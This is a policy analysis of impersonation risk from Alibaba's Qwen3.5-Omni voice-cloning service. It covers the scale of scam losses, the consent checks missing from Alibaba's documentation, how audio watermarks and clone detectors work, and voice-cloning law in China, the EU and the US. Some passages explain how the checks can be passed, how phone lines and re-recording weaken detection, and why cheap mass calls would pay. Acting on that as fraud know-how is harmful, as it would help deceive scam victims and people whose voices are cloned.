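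Americans reported losing $2.95 billion to impostor scams in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, but that total includes scams by callers using their own voices. A *Variety* article from April 2025, which *RealityTest* cites, reported $200 million in losses from deepfake-enabled fraud so far that year, but deepfakes include faked images and video as well as voices. Neither figure isolates losses from cloned voices, let alone from cloned voices that can converse.

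### What Qwen3.5-Omni adds to existing tools

Qwen3.5-Omni may add little to impersonation because impostors already had plenty of alternatives. Anyone could download Alibaba's own Qwen3-TTS to clone a voice and use other programs to supply the text for it to read. Bhatti and colleagues describe ViKing, an earlier research system that joined a language model, a speech generator and a telephone connection. In controlled experiments, it obtained sensitive information from a substantial share of the people it called. Other software changes a human caller's voice as they speak, so a person can hold the conversation in a copied voice.

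A careful criminal also has good reason to prefer a downloaded model, because it is harder to police. Once somebody has Qwen3-TTS on their own computer, Alibaba can't see what they do with it or take it back. Qwen3.5-Omni runs only on Alibaba's servers. Each cloned voice has a unique name that includes the date and time it was created, and Alibaba Cloud tells developers to use the same account to create a voice and to converse in it. The company should therefore be able to find the account behind a clone and close it.

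This protection depends on somebody discovering which service produced the voice. The father would have only a telephone number and his memory of the call. Barrington and colleagues point out that most detection software analyses recordings afterwards, so it can't warn him during the call. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) finds that voice detection also lags behind detection of fake images and video. The money could be gone by the time Alibaba closed the account.

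Qwen3.5-Omni could have a larger effect on impersonation because it combines cloning and conversation in one service and speaks 29 languages, while Qwen3-TTS speaks ten. Someone who speaks only English could have a clone talk to victims in Korean or Turkish. The clone might sound less like the original speaker in another language, but this matters less when the victim has never heard that person speak.

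An impostor can do serious harm even with a low success rate. At 2 yuan a call, an impostor whose clone convinced one person in 20 would spend about 40 yuan on calls for each success. A human caller would have to be far more persuasive to make the calls worthwhile.

The model would probably add little to a carefully planned fraud against one family or company, because a human with a voice changer can improvise better. It could be more useful for making cheap calls to many strangers, particularly in languages the impostor doesn't speak. How much more useful depends on whether impostors would use a service that can identify their account when they could download something similar, and there is no good evidence on that yet.

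Participants in *You Creep! It Really Worked!* saw agreeing on a code word with family and friends as the only immediate defence against calls from a supposed relative. Better cloning and faster replies don't weaken this defence, because a caller who sounds right still has to know the word. It doesn't help with a call from a supposed tax official, because people don't have code words with tax officials.

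## Consent, labelling and the law on cloned voices

A voice-cloning service can prevent some impersonation by refusing to clone a voice. Suppose a live-stream shop takes 15 seconds of a well-known actor's voice from an interview and uploads it to Alibaba for cloning without asking him. Alibaba's terms forbid this, but its cloning instructions describe no step that would prevent it.

Once the clone exists, the actor has to rely on software that recognises synthetic speech, and on the law. The law mostly favours him against the shop, but his legal position against Alibaba is much weaker.

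### What Alibaba requires

Alibaba Cloud's cloning instructions cover consent in two sentences, which say that the customer is responsible for "the ownership and legal use" of the voice and should read the service agreement. A cloning request has no field for the speaker's name or a statement from the speaker.

Qwen Cloud's customer agreement (2026) goes further and bans impersonation and violations of publicity rights, which let people control the commercial use of their identity. Customers also guarantee that they have the necessary consents for whatever they upload, and must cover Alibaba's costs if someone sues the company over it.

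The actor probably can't sue the shop for breaking this guarantee to Alibaba, because the agreement bars outsiders from enforcing its terms under Singapore's law on third-party rights.

The rules for free trials are stricter. Alibaba Cloud's terms for Model Studio, its AI model platform, allow trial users to clone only their own voices and to use the clones only for evaluation. The company promises to delete the original recording after cloning. For the paid service, Alibaba could have required the speaker's consent rather than limiting customers to their own voices, since a hotel, for example, has to be able to clone its receptionist's voice.

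Alibaba Cloud's *Custom Voice*, a guide to cloning voices for automated telephone calls, covers a separate product that uses the CosyVoice model. It tells customers to get explicit consent from the person in the recording and rules out celebrity voices. However, the form it describes asks only for a name, an audio file, one setting and optional notes, so this product may have better rules than Qwen3.5-Omni but no better checks on whether customers follow them.

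Customers of the paid service can delete a clone at any time, but the actor can't, because the deletion request requires the customer's key. Alibaba doesn't specify in the instructions how long it keeps the original sample. The company promises in its overview of Alibaba Cloud's *Service Agreements* not to train models on what customers send through its APIs, but this promise doesn't cover deletion.

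### What the checks can catch

The server can optionally compare the sample with a transcript, but this doesn't guard against misuse because the customer supplies both. The shop can pass by typing out what the actor said in the interview. A match confirms which words are in the recording, but not who spoke them or whether the speaker agreed to a clone.

In a real consent check, the provider would choose a sentence for the speaker to read aloud, and software would compare that voice with the voice in the sample. The shop would fail this check because the actor never said the sentence in his interview. People can fool such a check, for instance with a clone from another service, but it would stop those who have only an old recording.

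Alibaba also rejects samples that contain political, sexual or violent language. This rule could block a scene from one of the actor's crime dramas but would allow an interview about his favourite recipes.

Other checks could come later, when the shop uses the voice. Alibaba's *Model Governance*, a page on the company's rules for Qwen, says that Alibaba enforces its ban on impersonation through automated checks, human review and user reports, and can limit or close accounts. Qwen Cloud commits to less, since its agreement says only that it "may" use automated detection. Software that checked only the words would find an ordinary sales pitch for kettles. It would have to compare the voice with recordings of famous people to detect impersonation.

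Alibaba may have safeguards that it doesn't document. How likely this is depends on the safeguard:

- **A consent step** is probably absent. The customer would have to complete it, so the instructions would have to mention it, and they contain a full sample program that goes from a recording to a conversation without one.
- **A watermark**, a hidden signal in the sound, could well exist without appearing in the instructions, because the customer wouldn't need to do anything.
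- **A comparison with famous voices** could also exist. Alibaba would have a reason to keep it quiet, since publishing the list would help people to get around it.

The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* describes no consent check or watermark in its account of the model's design and training, and its evaluation has categories for understanding and speech generation but none for misuse. Companies often build consent checks and watermarks into the service around a model, which a technical report may not cover, so Qwen3.5-Omni's service may still have them.

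An outsider could easily check for a consent step. With a volunteer's permission, a researcher could upload her recording from the researcher's own account and see whether the service required anything from her. Testing for a watermark is harder because an outsider wouldn't know what signal to look for.

### What other providers require

Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, reviewed six voice cloning services in March 2025. Four (ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify) had no technical way to ensure that the speaker had consented. Consumer Reports could use these four to clone a voice from publicly available audio, typically after ticking a box to confirm that it had the right to do so. The other two made this harder. Descript had the speaker read out a consent statement, and Resemble AI required a live recording for the first clone.

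The review came out a year before Qwen3.5-Omni, and the companies may have changed their rules since. By the review's standard, Alibaba's documented process would belong with the weaker four.

Large American companies have tended to be more cautious. The table gives the rules that each company documented in 2025, except for Alibaba, whose entry is from 2026:

| Service | Evidence of the speaker's consent | Who could use it |
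| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft personal voice | A recorded statement, which software compares with the sample | Customers Microsoft had approved |
| Google Chirp 3 instant custom voice | A recorded statement | Customers Google had approved |
| ElevenLabs professional cloning | The speaker reads a text shown on the screen | Subscribers to more expensive plans |
| ElevenLabs instant cloning | The customer's word | Most paying subscribers |
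| Qwen3.5-Omni | The customer's word | Account holders |

ElevenLabs also blocked the cloning of some politicians' voices. Such a list can protect the famous people on it, but not ordinary people.

Making everyone read a statement is open to the reasonable objection that some people want a clone because illness has taken their voice, and they have only old recordings. A provider could handle those cases manually. For the hotel, a statement would add perhaps a minute to a recording session that has to take place anyway, so the burden on honest customers seems small.

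### How a watermark works

An audio watermark is a faint pattern that a provider adds to generated speech so that software can recognise it later. In a simple version, the provider has a secret list of numbers *w*, each either 1 or −1, and adds a tiny multiple of it to the sound *x*:

*y* = *x* + α*w*.

To check a recording, the detector multiplies each sample by the matching number in the secret list and averages the products. Ordinary speech is unrelated to the list, so the products mostly cancel out and the average is close to 0. For watermarked speech, the average is close to α.

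Suppose the speech has a typical size of 1, α is 0.01, and the recording lasts five seconds at 24,000 samples per second. If the samples behave like independent noise, the average for unmarked speech varies by about

1 ÷ √120,000 ≈ 0.003.

A result of 0.01 is then about 3.5 times the usual variation, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the pattern is only a hundredth as strong as the speech. Newer systems train one neural network to add the pattern and another to find it, but detection still depends on knowing what to look for.

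Telephone calls weaken the pattern. A traditional line removes high frequencies, and compression discards details people can't hear, which is where a watermark has to be placed. If a call halves the strength of the pattern, the detector in this example needs four times as much speech, or 20 seconds, for an equally reliable result. Re-recording through a loudspeaker adds echo and noise, and can shift the timing so that the pattern no longer lines up with the list.

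*How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI models?* (2025) tested nine watermarking methods against 22 kinds of alteration, and none survived all 22. Watermarks are therefore more reliable for identifying an unaltered file than a voice on the phone.

A missing watermark also proves little, because the speech may come from another provider or from a downloaded model that adds no mark. The actor can't check for Alibaba's watermark, if there is one, unless Alibaba gives him a detection tool.

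### How a clone detector works

A clone detector doesn't need the provider's cooperation. Its developers collect real and synthetic speech and train a network to tell them apart. To check a new recording, the software typically does the following:

1. It turns the recording into numbers that describe the sound from moment to moment, often with a network that has already learned from a large amount of speech.
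2. A classifier looks for traces of synthesis in these numbers and produces a score.
3. The software compares the score with a threshold and labels the recording real or synthetic.

With a lower threshold, a detector catches more clones but also wrongly flags more real recordings. Researchers often report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of clones the detector misses equals the share of real recordings it wrongly flags.

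Detectors can work on telephone audio if their developers prepare them for it. In ASVspoof 2021, a competition for such software, the best entry had an equal error rate of 1.32% on speech sent through telephone and internet call systems. On a separate test with other kinds of compression and more varied sources, the lowest rate was 15.64%.

Re-recording also makes synthetic speech harder to tell from real speech. For *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025), Müller, Kawa and colleagues played both kinds through loudspeakers and recorded them again with various microphones. The best detector's equal error rate rose from 4.7% to 18.2%. Training it on simulated room echo lowered the rate only to 11.0%.

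Because most calls are genuine, these error rates would produce many false alarms. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 calls use a cloned voice. At an error rate of 18.2%, the detector would catch about eight of them and raise 180 false alarms, so only about 4% of its warnings would be right. At 4.7%, about 17% would be right. A bank could still reasonably respond to a warning by asking for more proof of identity, but not by hanging up.

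Detectors are more useful to the actor. He already knows that he isn't hosting the stream, and its audio is clearer than a phone call's. A detector's result could support his complaint to the platform.

### China

Article 1023 of China's Civil Code protects a person's voice directly by applying the rules on portraits to it, according to a presentation published by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. In general, nobody may use another person's portrait or voice without consent. This rule binds the shop, as the user of the clone, and can also bind a company that makes one.

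The Beijing Internet Court applied the rule to AI in April 2024. A voice actor surnamed Yin had recorded audiobooks for a media company. The company gave recordings to a software company, which used them to build an AI voice that eventually reached the public through an app. The court held that her rights extended to the AI voice because listeners could recognise her in it. Owning the copyright in the recordings didn't entitle the media company to allow the cloning.

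The media company and the software company had to pay her 250,000 yuan. The resellers and the app's operator didn't have to pay damages, because the court found them not at fault. A provider can therefore be liable in China, but the software company had built and sold that particular voice, whereas Alibaba supplies a tool and its customer chooses whose voice to copy.

In a case much closer to the shop's, the same court has since ruled against a company that promoted its books with an AI copy of a well-known education expert's voice.

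Rules on personal data may also apply. According to WIPO's presentation, a Chinese standard classes voiceprints as sensitive, so a developer needs a singer's explicit consent before extracting their voiceprint to train a model. Alibaba clones a voice without any training, so this argument doesn't directly apply. But China's Personal Information Protection Law also covers other uses of sensitive data, and generally requires separate consent for them.

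Under separate rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, providers of services that can edit people's voices must prompt users to inform the person concerned and get that person's separate consent. The instructions for Qwen3.5-Omni mention legal use but not informing the speaker, so they seem a weak way to meet this duty. The guide for the telephone product comes closer. The same rules require providers to verify their users' identities, which helps to trace the shop but doesn't establish that the actor agreed.

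Labelling rules followed on 1 September 2025, and they divide the work:

- The provider adds a label that people can notice, such as a spoken notice or a distinctive sound at the start of a recording, and a hidden one in the file's metadata (the information stored alongside the sound).
- The platform checks for hidden labels and warns viewers about content that is or may be synthetic.
- The user who publishes the content declares that AI made it.

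A provider may leave out the noticeable label if a user asks, but it must keep a record of the request and explain the user's own duty to label. Nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label.

Hidden labels don't work well for live speech. According to a comment in Alibaba Cloud's sample code, the API for finished recordings returns raw sound, and the customer's program has to add the header that makes it a normal audio file. Raw sound has nowhere to store metadata. A watermark in the sound itself would solve this, but the Chinese rules encourage watermarks and don't require them.

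Since 1 February 2026, China has also required sellers who use an AI-generated host in a shopping stream to label the host and keep reminding viewers that it isn't a real person. These rules focus on generated images and video, so it is less clear how they apply to a cloned voice speaking over product pictures. The general labelling rules would still cover that voice.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act deals with transparency, not consent. Its main duties for synthetic speech took effect on 2 August 2026. Under changes that EU negotiators agreed in May, providers with systems already on the market got until 2 December to mark their output. This extension would cover Qwen3.5-Omni, which came out in March.

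The provider must ensure that synthetic audio carries a mark that software can detect. It must also design systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. A guest who rings the hotel and hears the receptionist's clone would therefore need to be told that the voice is an AI.

If the business that uses the system publishes a deepfake, it also has to disclose that the content is artificial. Deepfakes include audio that falsely appears to be a real person speaking. The Act doesn't impose this disclosure duty on people who use AI for purely personal purposes.

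The EU AI Act applies to Alibaba because it covers any provider that offers its systems in the EU, wherever the provider is based. Qwen Cloud's customers in the European Economic Area contract with a Dutch subsidiary. The agreement requires customers to label or watermark output where the law demands it, but a contract can't transfer the provider's own legal duty to mark output. Unless Alibaba adds a mark that it doesn't document, it may not comply with the Act. For a large company, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

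Consent comes under other laws. A voice recording is personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation, so the shop would need a legal basis for uploading it. National laws on personality rights also matter. In August 2025, a Berlin court ordered a YouTuber to pay €4,000 to Manfred Lehmann, the German voice of Bruce Willis. The YouTuber had used an AI voice that sounded like Lehmann's in two videos advertising his online shop. The sum was an estimate of what a licence would have cost, so it is a weak deterrent.

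### The United States

The United States has no general federal law against cloning a voice. Members of Congress reintroduced the NO FAKES Act in April 2025. It would give people a national right to control digital replicas of their voice and likeness, but it doesn't appear to have passed.

In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, so callers who use them need prior consent from the people they ring, with some exceptions. A person who gets an unlawful call can sue for $500, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate. The duty falls on the caller, and in some cases on the phone company, but not normally on the company that made the voice.

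A scammer who rang the receptionist's father using a cloned voice would break this law. A hotel whose AI only answers incoming calls wouldn't, because the guest makes the call. The FCC's view has been less secure since June 2025, when the Supreme Court decided that district courts don't have to follow the agency's interpretation of the Act.

The Federal Trade Commission has a rule against impersonating businesses and government bodies, which covers someone posing as a tax official. In 2024 the agency proposed extending the rule to the impersonation of individuals, which would cover someone posing as a victim's daughter, but it doesn't appear to have done so. Ordinary fraud laws apply to both kinds of impersonation.

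State laws offer the actor more:

- **Tennessee's ELVIS Act**, in force since July 2024, protects a person's voice, including simulations of it. It can also reach the makers of tools, but only if the tool's main purpose is to produce people's voices or likenesses without permission. Qwen3.5-Omni has many other uses, so Alibaba is probably safe from this part.
- **California** allows people to sue over the commercial use of their voice. In a 1988 case that the singer Bette Midler brought against Ford, a federal appeals court held that this protection extends to a deliberate imitation of a well-known singer's distinctive voice in an advertisement.
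- **New York** requires written consent to use a living person's voice in advertising. A newer law makes advertisers disclose synthetic performers, but it concerns invented people, not copies of recognisable ones.

In the most relevant case about a provider, also in New York, two voice actors sued Lovo, one of the companies in Consumer Reports' review, for selling AI versions of their voices. In July 2025 a federal judge dismissed their trademark claims and most of their copyright claims, but let their claims under New York's publicity and consumer protection laws proceed. As in the Beijing case, the company was selling particular voices, so the decision doesn't establish that a provider is liable for a voice its customer uploads.

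### A seller with an actor's voice

The shop now streams every evening in the actor's voice. This table shows who has the main duty under each set of rules:

| Rule | The shop | Alibaba |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China: right to one's voice | Needs the actor's consent | Possibly liable if at fault |
| China: deep synthesis | Should inform the actor and get separate consent | Has to prompt the shop to do so |
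| China: labelling | Declares the content as AI-made | Adds labels, with an exception on request |
| EU: AI Act | Discloses the deepfake | Marks the audio |
| EU: national personality rights | Generally needs consent | Depends on the country |
| US: state publicity laws | Needs consent | Usually liable only in special cases |
| US: rules on AI calls | Don't apply to a stream | Don't apply to a stream |

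In China, the actor has a strong claim against the shop, whose use of his voice is plainly commercial. He has to show that listeners can recognise him, which is easier for a famous actor than for a receptionist. He can demand that the shop stop using the voice, apologise and pay damages. If the stream gives the impression that he recommends the kettles, the shop may also be breaking the rules on false advertising.

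An "AI-generated" label would meet the shop's duty to tell viewers that the voice is synthetic, but the actor could still have a claim because he hasn't agreed to its use. If he had agreed and the shop left out the label, he would have no claim, but the regulator could penalise the shop.

The actor's claim against Alibaba is harder. The company could point out that the shop had guaranteed it had the right to use the voice, and that nothing in a kettle advertisement looked suspicious. He could reply that Alibaba asked for no evidence of consent when competitors did, and that its instructions to customers don't include informing the speaker. His position would improve if he reported the voice and Alibaba left it running, because the company could no longer say it didn't know. No court appears to have decided such a case about Qwen3.5-Omni.

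He would probably complain first to the streaming platform, which can take down the stream faster than a court can. Because the stream is public, he can see which account is responsible, as Wen Zhengrong could. The receptionist's father, who was called by someone posing as his daughter, has legal rights at least as strong, but he may never find out whom to sue.
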